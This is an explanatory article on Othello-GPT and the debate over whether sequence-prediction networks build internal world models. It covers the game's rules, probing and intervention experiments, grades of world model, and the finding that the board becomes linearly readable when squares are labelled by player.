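# Othello-GPT and the dispute over world models in sequence predictors

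## The question, the game and the terms

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on these lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, yet it almost always proposed a legal next move. They could also read the position on the board, square by square, from the numbers the network computed internally.

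The result matters beyond board games because Othello-GPT is a sequence predictor, a model trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. Large language models are first trained the same way, on pieces of text instead of moves. Some researchers think such training can teach a model only about the sequence itself. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained on the form of language alone cannot learn meaning. Others suspect that learning to predict a sequence well enough may lead a system to represent whatever produces it. Games make this easier to test because a short program can compute the exact Othello position after any list of moves, which gives researchers a right answer to check the network against, whereas nobody can write down the process behind a newspaper article. Toshniwal and colleagues had already used this advantage with a chess model that appeared to track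 the board.

### Two readings of good performance

A deflationist explains good prediction by surface statistics, meaning correlations among the items of a sequence that do not describe the process producing it. A related explanation is the bag of heuristics, a collection of separate local rules that are each right only some of the time but whose combined output is usually right. The deflationist keeps to such explanations until there is evidence of something more. An inflationist starts by assuming a richer capacity, such as an internal model of the game, and gives up that assumption only when the evidence rules it out.

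The labels "inflationist" and "deflationist" come from a dispute over whether language models have mental states. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call people inflationists if they accept at least some attributions of mental states to language models, and deflationists if they accept none. The dispute over Othello-GPT is narrower, since asking whether a network computes the state of the board doesn't require supposing that it believes anything.

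The deflationary default rests on the principle of parsimony that one should not credit a system with a richer capacity when a simpler one would produce the same performance. The principle matters most when performance turns out to be fragile. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor had concluded that the student understood arithmetic, and now has to consider cheating or memorised answers. Similarly, a model that had a capacity would succeed on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails on one of them, the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes either, and confidence that the model has it should drop.

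Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this inference can be informative, but they object to drawing it from isolated failures, which may have some other cause. Language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", probably because they receive the word as two or three chunks and have no direct access to its letters. The error seems to reflect the form of the input more than an inability to count.

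Parsimony alone also seems unlikely to settle the matter, because it is unclear which explanation it favours. The rules of Othello fit on a page, while a list of correlations good enough for nearly every game would be enormous, so by one measure the board is the simpler hypothesis. But the result in practice depends on which solution training finds first. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that neural networks tend to learn shallow shortcuts and keep using them until they stop working.

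The two camps expect different things inside the network. A deflationist expects no representation of the board, or only a partial one made up of rules of thumb that are tied to particular moves and regions and contradict each other in positions the training games rarely reached. An inflationist expects a single representation of the whole board, which the predictions depend on regardless of the moves that led there. Because both expect good results on ordinary games, such results do little to decide between them.

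### Othello, and what a list of moves leaves out

Two players, Black and White, play on a board with eight columns, labelled a to h from left to right, and eight rows, labelled 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5. Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more enemy discs lies between it and another disc of the mover's colour. All enemy discs enclosed this way, in any direction, flip to the mover's colour. Discs never move or leave the board. A player without a legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

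World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello* list four possible first moves for Black: c4, d3, e6 and f5. If Black plays f5, the white disc on e5 sits between the new disc and the black disc on d5, so it turns black.

```
     c d e f            c d e f
  3  . . . .         3  . . . .
  4  . W B .         4  . W B .
  5  . B W .         5  . B B B
  6  . . . .         6  . . . .
      start           after Black f5
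```

That flip changes White's legal moves. Had it been White's turn in the starting position, White could have played c5, d6, e3 or f4. The moves c5 and e3 are no longer legal because each needed a white disc on e5 to trap a black disc in between. But f6 is now legal, because e5 holds a black disc on the diagonal between f6 and White's disc on d4. White can now play d6, f4 or f6.

In *Othello*, a handbook for players, Rose (2005) follows the same opening for six moves: f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5. During these moves the disc on e5 turns black, then white, then black, then white again. The move list never mentions e5, because that square is occupied from the start and a transcript records only moves, not flips. A reader has to work out the colour of e5 from the other moves, and the same is true of every disc that a later move might have flipped.

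The moves also interact. White's last move, c5, turned e5 white only because White's previous move, f4, had turned f5 white, which provided the other end of the line. Because no move makes a fixed contribution to a square's colour that could be added to the others, Li and colleagues describe the board state (which squares are empty, and which player's disc is on each of the others) as in general a nonlinear function of the moves. It is easier to work out whether a square is occupied, because the occupied squares are the central four and those already in the list of moves. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has a word for each square on which a player can place a disc but none for a pass, so you cannot always work out whose turn it is by counting moves.

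Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If Black plays e6, White f6 and Black f5, the position is identical to the one after Black f5, White f6 and Black e6. To a system that predicts from surface patterns, these are two different sequences, but under the rules of Othello the same moves are legal after both.

(The square names here follow the standard notation, with the column first. Li and colleagues put the row first, so their names do not match these.)

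### From a list of moves to a prediction

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network that underlies today's large language models. Its input is a sequence of units called tokens, each of which stands for one of the 60 squares outside the centre. The network looks up a vector for each token, a list of 512 numbers learned in training, and passes these vectors through eight layers.

Each layer does two things. Attention lets every position in the row collect information from the positions before it, though never from those after it. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector already there, and this running vector is the residual stream. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the step as

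h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. It follows that the final vector is the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added. Something that an early layer writes into the stream stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the most recent move into a score for each of the 60 squares, and the square with the highest score is the prediction. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. Training consists of comparing the scores with the move that actually came next and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error, over millions of games. At no point does the board enter into it.

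A transformer uses the same number of layers for every prediction, which limits how it could work out the board. A person with a transcript replays it one move at a time, which late in a game means more than fifty updates, each depending on the one before. In Othello-GPT, a layer can use only results from the layer below, at its own position or earlier ones, so the longest chain of dependent steps is eight layers, whether the list has five moves or fifty-five. Eight layers are too few to replay a long game move by move, so if the network reaches the right board, it must work out the effects of many moves in parallel.

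### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. For Othello, the fact is the state of one square. A linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 activations, one each for empty, black and white, and picks the state with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with an extra layer between the activations and the answer. Researchers fit both kinds of probe on positions where they know the board, then score them on positions not used for fitting.

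High accuracy can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may be computing the board state itself. A large enough probe could take activations that store only the list of moves and work out the flips, in which case its success would reflect the probe more than the model. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing its results with those of the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Second, the model may contain the information without using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. An accurate probe therefore establishes only a correlation between the activations and the board.

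To test whether a correlation is causal, researchers intervene by changing activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the board decoded by their probe differed from the real one in a single square, then let the network finish its computation.

The position after Black's f5 illustrates the logic. The disc on e5 is black, and White may play d6, f4 or f6. Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that the probe reads e5 as white and every other square as before. On this altered board, White could no longer play f6 but could play c5, e3 and g5, as well as d6 and f4. If the network's predictions depend on the board that the probe reads, the score for f6 should fall and the scores for c5, e3 and g5 should rise. If the network does not use that information, its predictions should stay roughly the same. No legal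 game could produce the altered board, because Black's f5 would have flipped nothing, so the position could not have appeared in the network's training data.

The direction of the change matters because scrambling activations at random would also disturb the predictions, but would reveal little about the mechanism. Millière and Buckner therefore ask that the effect match what the hypothesis predicts and that mere disruption cannot explain it. They also report a condition from the philosophy of representation, that a pattern that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. A network that plays correctly for a board other than the actual one seems to be a fair example.

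### Four grades of world model

In this debate, a world model is an internal representation of the process that generates the data. In some branches of AI, a world model must also be a simulator that a system can use to try out actions before taking them. Most of the work on Othello-GPT tests only whether the network represents the current state of the game.

Three of the Othello-GPT researchers later gave this a mathematical form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, start with a world W (here, the game in progress) and an observation function α that turns the world into input (here, the move list). Let f₁ be the network's computation up to some layer. A world model is then a space M, here the possible board states, together with a function φ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M, such that

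φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

The equation means that reading the board off the activations must give the same answer as looking at the board. Both φ and g have to be simple, because an unrestricted g could produce almost anything. In practice, g is a probe. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

They also count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could have extracted M from the raw input. In Othello, this rules out the distinction between occupied and empty squares, because a linear function can extract it directly from the move list. The colours of the discs can still qualify, because working them out takes more than a linear function of the moves.

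The definition requires a model to be present in the activations but doesn't specify what the network does with it. People use the same term for four different claims, each with its own test.

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple probe recovers the state of the world from the activations, clearly better than it could from the raw input or from an untrained network. |
| Causally used | When researchers edit the activations so that the probe reports another state, the output becomes what would be correct in that other state. |
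| Coherent | The model treats all histories that lead to the same state alike, and treats histories that lead to different states differently. |
| Transferable | When the model learns or performs a new task in the same world, it draws on its representation of that world's state. |

van Duijn and colleagues draw a two-way distinction along similar lines. They speak of a world model in a weak sense when the state is decodable, and in a strong sense when the model is also coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation to new situations. Keeping those requirements apart is useful because a system can meet some and miss others. An edit to one square might steer the next move exactly as predicted while the network still gives different answers after f5, f6, e6 and after e6, f6, f5, and in that case the board would be causally used without being coherent.

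Testing for coherence is harder than it looks in the table. Two different positions may allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal several turns later, so a researcher has to compare longer continuations as well. Coherent behaviour also doesn't prove that a program contains a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by finding the move sequence in a lookup table, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. This is a reason to consider coherence together with the evidence from probes and interventions.

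Transferability concerns tasks the model was not trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a world model as a set of states plus a mapping φ from each input x to a state, and counts a new task as belonging to that world if the right answer depends on the state alone, y = g(φ(x)). Deciding from a move list whether Black has more discs than White would be such a task. The paper lets a model adapt to new tasks, then examines how it extends what it has learned to inputs it was not shown. A model that uses its board representation for the new task should give the same answer for any two games that have reached the same position, even if their move lists differ. A model that relies instead on features of the list, such as which squares were played early, is not using that representation, even if a probe can still read it.

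## The 2022 experiment: finding a board in the model's activations

Li and colleagues released their paper in October 2022 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Toshniwal and colleagues had inferred from a chess model's predictions that it tracked the board, but they had not examined how the network represented the board internally. Li and colleagues set out to examine this in a model trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise.

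### Training on random games and expert games

They trained separate copies of the network on two collections of games. For the "synthetic" collection, a program played random legal moves, producing 20 million games for training and 3.8 million for testing. For the "championship" collection, they combined two online archives of games between human players, about 140,500 in all, and kept a fifth for testing.

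Random games are useful because they contain no strategy. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), every legal move was equally likely to come next. The best possible prediction therefore gives all legal moves the same probability and illegal moves none. A network can approach that prediction only by finding some way to tell legal moves from illegal ones.

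Each of the network's eight layers has eight attention heads, which work in parallel to collect information from earlier moves. Training started from random weights, including random vectors for the 60 squares. Nothing in the input marks c4 and c5 as neighbours, so the network starts with no information about how the squares are arranged.

Li and colleagues checked whether each network's highest-scoring move was legal at every step of every test game. The network trained on synthetic games picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the network trained on championship games 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%.

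The championship network may have done worse because it had to learn strategy along with the rules, or because it had less training data. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, an online discussion of the paper, first suggested that the network was too small to learn both, but later called the amount of data a likelier cause. The synthetic network had nearly 180 times as many training games, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

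The test is also lenient, because it checks only the network's top move. A network that could find one legal move in every position would pass even if it could not identify the others.

### Could the network have memorised its games?

Li and colleagues next built a "skewed" training set of 20 million games that excluded one of Black's four possible first moves. The four are mirror images or rotations of one another, so leaving one out removes a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set had an error rate of 0.02%. Even if that figure is an average over all four openings and every mistake came in games with the missing one, the error rate in those games would be only about 0.08%.

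A network that had only stored whole games could not have done this. But many of the test positions may also have occurred in training games, because games that start differently can reach the same board. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they wanted to rule out memorisation of the input, which consists of moves rather than boards.

The result doesn't exclude local rules either, since a bag of heuristics might pass this test as easily as a model of the board would. The square missing from the openings still appears in the training games as a later move, and a rule of thumb about which discs a move there usually flips could carry over to games that begin with it.

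### Probing each layer

Li and colleagues took the network's activation vector at the most recent move after each layer and trained probes to read the board from it. They used a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as empty, black or white. They fitted the probes on 80% of the data and measured their errors on the rest.

They first tried linear probes, then nonlinear ones with the form

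p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x)),

where x is the vector of 512 activations. The matrix W₂ turns x into a set of intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores, which softmax converts into probabilities. Without the ReLU step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single one and the probe would be linear.

The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on 47% of squares.

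| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
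| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, or about 13 wrong squares on a 64-square board, and was only slightly lower on trained networks than on an untrained one. The nonlinear probes did much better. On the network trained on synthetic games, their error fell with every layer up to the seventh, where they got about one square per board wrong. This decline is what one would expect if the network computed the board state gradually.

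Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for a while, and less accurate for squares that had just changed or had not changed for a long time. Li and colleagues interpret this as a delay in updating the board followed by some forgetting. A program that kept a single up-to-date board would show neither, so the pattern may be an early hint that the network's board is less orderly than the average accuracy suggests.

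The researchers also compared the probes' weights with the layout of the board. Each probe has a weight vector for its square, and they projected the 64 vectors into three dimensions and joined those of neighbouring squares. The probes for the trained network produced a curved but recognisable grid, while those for an untrained network produced a more jumbled shape, though not an entirely random one. This is weaker evidence than the error rates, because the grid might only reflect that neighbouring squares tend to be in similar states.

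### How much of the board did the probe supply?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how much a nonlinear probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to read parts of speech from a language model, then gave the same probes a control task in which each word had a randomly chosen label. The model can't have represented those labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Because the nonlinear probe did nearly as well on random labels, its high score on the real task was weak evidence about what the model represented.

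It isn't obvious how to build such a control for Othello. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that random labels suit properties of individual words, and that it is less clear how to use them for anything larger. Li and colleagues relied on the comparison with an untrained network, which preserves a good deal of information about the moves. If the nonlinear probes could work out the flips from any encoding of the move list, they should have done well there too, but their error on the untrained network was never below 25%.

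This comparison makes it unlikely that the probe computed the board state entirely by itself, but the probe may have done part of the computation. The trained network might hold partial results, such as which player last flipped discs along a given line, which the probe then combines to determine a disc's colour.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the released network and compared the probes with another baseline, which predicts the board by ignoring flips and leaving every disc in the colour it had when placed. A linear probe for black, white and empty got 74.5% of squares right, less than this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips in a linear form. A nonlinear probe did better, at 89.2%, but fell well short of the 98.3% that Li and colleagues obtained at the seventh layer. The exact accuracy seems to depend a good deal on how the probing is done.

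Even a perfect probe would not have shown whether the network used the information the probe detected. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes accurately detected a property in a language model's activations, but the model's predictions hardly suffered when researchers removed that property. Li and colleagues therefore went on to intervene on Othello-GPT's activations.

### Editing the board

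For each intervention they chose a target board B′, which differed in one square from the board B that the probe decoded, and changed the activations x in small steps:

x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to the states on the target board. The derivative gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. This is the same kind of gradient descent used to train a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change. After enough steps, the probe predicts B′ instead of B.

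Editing a single layer only partly worked. Li and colleagues changed only the vector at the most recent move. The vectors at earlier moves still carried information about the real game, and attention in later layers could bring it back. In one example, they changed a square at the fifth layer, and by the sixth the probe's output was the original colour again. They therefore repeated the edit after each layer until the last one, and in the later layers the new colour persisted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later compared the residual stream to scratch paper that several layers write parts of the board on and several layers read from, so controlling the board may require changes in more than one place.

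The results also depended on the layer where editing began. If editing began too early, the network had not yet computed a reliable board to change. If it began too late, the probe's output matched the new board, but too few layers remained for the predictions to adapt to it. Starting at the fourth layer and editing five layers in all worked best.

They tested this method on 2,000 cases, half with target boards that can arise in legal play and half with boards that cannot. For a target board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. This is a much stricter test than checking only the top move.

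| Target board | Average errors without editing | Average errors after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move among the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means the network's list was exactly right in at least 94% of the cases with reachable boards, and in at least 97% of those with unreachable boards.

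### What the unreachable boards add

If the edited board B′ is reachable in legal play, the edit's success has another possible explanation. The network might store only the list of moves, in a form from which the probe can compute the board. The edit might then make the activations resemble those from a different game that leads to B′. The network would predict moves that are legal after that game, giving the result Li and colleagues found, even though its activations never contained a board.

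This explanation fails for the unreachable boards, because no list of moves leads to them. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Kenneth Li gives the example of a board with two separate blocks of discs. Discs in Othello always form one connected group, since every new disc goes next to an existing one and none ever leaves the board. The network could not have learned from its training games which moves tend to follow such a position. It still predicted the legal moves, which suggests that it calculates them from the states of the squares, whether or not a game could produce those states.

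Li and colleagues call these boards "far from anything encountered in the training distribution". That may overstate the difference a little, since each board differs in only one square from one that did arise in a game. A move's legality depends on the discs along at most eight lines, and changing one square leaves most of those lines as they would be in ordinary play. A collection of local rules about lines of discs would also identify the legal moves on these boards.

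Another limitation is that the edit comes after the network has begun to work out the board. It tests how later layers use the states of the squares but doesn't show how earlier layers computed them. Those layers may have used the rules of Othello or many approximations that agree with them in most games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the predictable change in the legal moves as strong evidence that the network uses an internal stand-in for the board, which seems right. It also concludes that the network has a systematic understanding of the game, which is harder to justify from edits to one square at a time.

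### The board, or only the legal moves?

*Large language models learn to represent the world* raises an objection that its author could not answer. In most positions, the list of legal moves already reveals a good deal about the board. Perhaps the network computes only the legal moves, without representing a board, and the probe infers the board from them. Editing the "board" would then replace one list of legal moves with another, and we would expect the network's predictions to match the new list.

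This objection has some force because Li and colleagues edited the network up to and including the last layer, whose output goes straight to the step that scores the moves. Their edits could therefore have changed the scores directly. *MetaOthello* (2026), which used a similar method on networks trained on variants of the game, notes that editing every layer steers the output most strongly but may change more than it should.

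The rest of the evidence counts against the objection, though. If the edits worked by changing a list of legal moves, they should have worked best in the deepest layers, where that list is closest to complete. But edits confined to those layers were less effective, which Li and colleagues attribute to the lack of remaining computation. Similarly, a probe that inferred the board from the legal moves should be most accurate after the eighth layer, but the error there was 4.6%, compared with 1.7% after the seventh.

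Legal moves also contain too little information late in the game. With ten squares empty, a list of legal moves shows only whether each of those squares is playable, which is not nearly enough to determine the colours of the 54 discs on the board. Probes that depended on the list would do badly in such positions, so their average error would probably be higher than the observed 1.7%.

A direct test would be to train a probe on the network's final scores alone and see how much of the board it recovers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later made this part of their definitions, calling a world model "emergent" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the output.

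### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used the interventions to find which discs a prediction depended on. They recorded the probability p₀ that the network gave to a move, then edited the state of one square s and recorded the new probability pₛ. The difference p₀ − pₛ is the saliency of that square, which is large when the prediction depends on the square's current state. Repeating this for each square produces a map of the board, which they called a latent saliency map because it is based on the network's internal activations instead of its input.

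For the synthetic network, the squares with high saliency were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move flipped several discs in a line, only the first of them had high saliency, as should happen if the network calculates legality from the board. Suppose a player's new disc is followed by two enemy discs and then one of the player's own. If the second enemy disc changes colour, the first is still trapped between two of the player's discs and the move remains legal. If the first enemy disc changes colour instead, the new disc has no enemy disc next to it in that direction, so it traps nothing there.

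For the same reason, the maps can miss discs when a move flips more than one line. Any one of these lines is enough to make the move legal, so breaking one line has little effect on the prediction while another is intact. Li and colleagues left open how to recover this part of the rule from interventions.

The championship network's maps were less tidy. The squares that made the move legal usually had high saliency, but so did many others. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of strategy, since strong players choose moves by looking at the whole board. This is plausible, but the nonlinear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong on this network, or about six per board, so an edit guided by them may have changed more than the intended square. The network also made far more illegal moves, and some of the extra squares may belong to crude rules of thumb. It later did badly on the consistency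 tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, and this makes the rules-of-thumb explanation harder to dismiss.

### What Li and colleagues concluded

They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board internally and that its predictions depend on this representation. Of the grades of world model set out earlier, the probes support "decodable" and the interventions support "causally used", most clearly for the synthetic network. The experiments did not test the other two grades, "coherent" and "transferable".

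Kenneth Li illustrated the conclusion in The Gradient with a story about a crow that listens at a window while two people call out their Othello moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves too, and one of the players finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current position. When someone secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li claims only that the crow has a representation of the board that people can read and use to control what it does, and he takes no position on whether it understands the game.

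The story makes the result look a little cleaner than it was. The crow's seeds are visible to anyone, but Li and colleagues had to train a nonlinear probe to find the board in Othello-GPT. The crow also accepts the new arrangement after one change, while Othello-GPT tended to restore the old board until the researchers had repeated the edit over several layers. Li writes in the same essay that the later layers can predict moves from the edited activations without unwanted influence from the original moves. The need for repeated edits shows that this influence was present and that the method had to overcome it.

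He also mentions that the researchers knew the form of the board and the rules in advance, so they could train a probe for each of the 64 squares, with three possible states per square. Someone studying a language model knows at best a small part of the world the text is about. Belinkov describes this as a general limitation of probing, since a probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought to define.

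Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". But those probes had used only the labels black, white and empty, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg soon found that linear probes could read the board accurately with mine/theirs labels.

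## The board becomes linear when squares are labelled by player

The rules of Othello treat the two players alike. If every disc on the board changed colour and it were the other player's turn, the legal moves would stay the same. A network that predicts legal moves therefore has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, but it does not need to record which discs are black.

Neel Nanda tried labelling the squares by player in 2023. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, he, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the synthetic network that Li and colleagues had released. The probes classified each square as "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (a disc of the opponent) or "empty". They were 99.6% accurate, with about one wrong square in every four boards. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached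 at most 75%, or an average of 16 wrong squares per board.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network of the same design and got nearly the same result. The table gives the percentage of squares their linear probes got right after each layer.

| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
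| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

Accuracy rises through the first six layers with the new labels, much as it did for the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues, but it doesn't rise at all with the old labels.

### Why a linear probe fails on black and white

Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

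s = r · t.

Suppose the activations contain r and t along two separate directions. A linear probe computes a·r + b·t + c and answers "black" when the result is positive. To be right in all four cases, its weights must satisfy

- a + b + c > 0 (mine, Black to move, so black)
- −a − b + c > 0 (theirs, White to move, so black)
- a − b + c < 0 (mine, White to move, so white)
- −a + b + c < 0 (theirs, Black to move, so white).

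Adding the first two lines gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no such weights exist. Some weights get three of the four cases right, but researchers train probes by minimising cross-entropy, which is lowest at a = b = c = 0 when the four cases are equally common. The trained probe then gives black and white the same probability for every disc.

A nonlinear probe can multiply two features. Li and colleagues' probes probably did this to get each disc's colour, combining whether the disc belonged to the player to move with whose turn it was. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that a nonlinear probe might do some of the computation itself, although these probes seem to have done one multiplication per square rather than working out which discs were flipped.

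This explanation depends on the network also representing whose turn it is. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin tested this on a similar network and found that a linear probe could read the next player with more than 99% accuracy. Baldwin took passes into account, whereas Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg assigned "mine" by whether the move number was odd or even, which gives the wrong player after a pass.

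The figure of 75% also has a simple explanation. After n moves the board holds n + 4 discs, so over moves 1 to 59 the average is 34 discs on 64 squares. About 53% of squares are occupied and 47% are empty. A probe that could tell only which squares are empty, and guessed the colour of every disc, would score

0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.735.

That leaves little more than one percentage point for any information about colour. The network identifies the empty squares very early. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step, before that layer's feed-forward network had run.

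The division by player also appears in the network's attention heads. Some heads collect information only from every other move, and so from one player's moves. In the network of Hazineh and colleagues, such heads make up more than 99% of the third and fourth layers. The researchers found this pattern in the attention weights, without using a linear probe, so it doesn't depend on trying labels until some suit one.

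### Editing the board by adding a vector

If a direction in the activations stands for "this disc is mine", then moving the activations along it should change the predicted moves accordingly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested this with a much simpler edit than the gradient descent of Li and colleagues. At every layer they computed

x′ = x + α · w,

where w is the probe's direction for the new state of the square and α sets the strength. They ran 1,000 test cases and counted errors as in the earlier experiment.

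| Edit | Errors without editing | Errors with gradient descent | Errors with vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flips, the two methods work about equally well, but the vector edit is better evidence. Gradient descent can find a change that produces the desired probe output but also alters the activations in unintended ways. Adding one known vector is less likely to do this.

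Li and colleagues had only flipped discs, so erasing them was new. An erased disc usually sits on a square that appears in the list of moves, so the edit contradicts the network's input. The network still predicted the moves that would be legal if the square were empty, with an average of only 0.02 errors.

Like the earlier edits, the vector edits have little effect when they change too few layers. One possible reason is leftover information from earlier layers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest another, which is that the network may repair its own computation after an edit, as other researchers have observed in language models.

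### The direction for discs that have just flipped

The same paper describes another linear feature, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Because most squares do not flip on a given move, the researchers scored these probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the flipped discs with few false alarms. The score rose from 75 in the earliest activations they tested to 97 in the later ones.

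They also subtracted this direction for one disc that had just flipped, to see whether the network would continue as if the flip had not happened. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The direction affects the predictions, though less cleanly than the directions for "mine" and "empty".

A direction for flips fits well with the mine/theirs labels. The player to move changes every turn, so a disc that stays the same colour switches between "mine" and "theirs". A flipped disc stays "theirs" because it passes from the opponent to the player who just moved, who is now the opponent. To update the board after a move, a program would swap the label of every disc except the flipped ones. Othello-GPT has too few layers to repeat this update for a whole game, so the researchers treat the direction only as a hint about how it computes the board.

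### Legal moves that appear before the board

If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg looked for the first layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final scoring step to the activations after each layer to find the first layer where every legal move scored higher than every illegal one.

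Early in the game, the board usually came before the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the researchers loosened the requirement that all 64 squares be correct, first to 90% of squares and then to only the discs that made each legal move possible.

Late in the game, the network may well be able to predict legal moves without computing the whole board. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so checking only an empty square's immediate surroundings might often be enough. The probes also become less accurate at this stage. The network may stop computing the whole board because it has this shortcut, or it may have learned the shortcut because computing the board is too hard. Passes, which happen mostly late in the game, might also explain some of the lost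 accuracy, given how the researchers assigned the labels.

But the board still affects the predictions late in the game. When the researchers repeated their edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. Alternatively, early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board. The top prediction improves gradually. Applying the scoring step near the start of the network gives an illegal move 21.5% of the time, and the rate falls with each layer to 0.1% at the end.

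This is awkward for both camps. A deflationist can point out that some predictions are already correct when the model's internal board is not, as one would expect if the model used heuristics. An inflationist can reply that changing the internal board still changes those predictions. A model can evidently contain both a usable board and shortcuts that bypass it.

### What linearity changed in the dispute

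The linear result mostly answers the objection that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board. A weighted sum cannot compute the flips, so if a linear probe reads the colours correctly, the network must already have done most of that computation.

The linear representation also helps researchers trace how the model computes the board state. The residual stream is a sum, so a linear reading of it equals the sum of the readings of its parts. Researchers can therefore measure how much each layer, attention head or neuron pushes the reading for a square towards "mine", and use this to look for the rules that individual neurons implement.

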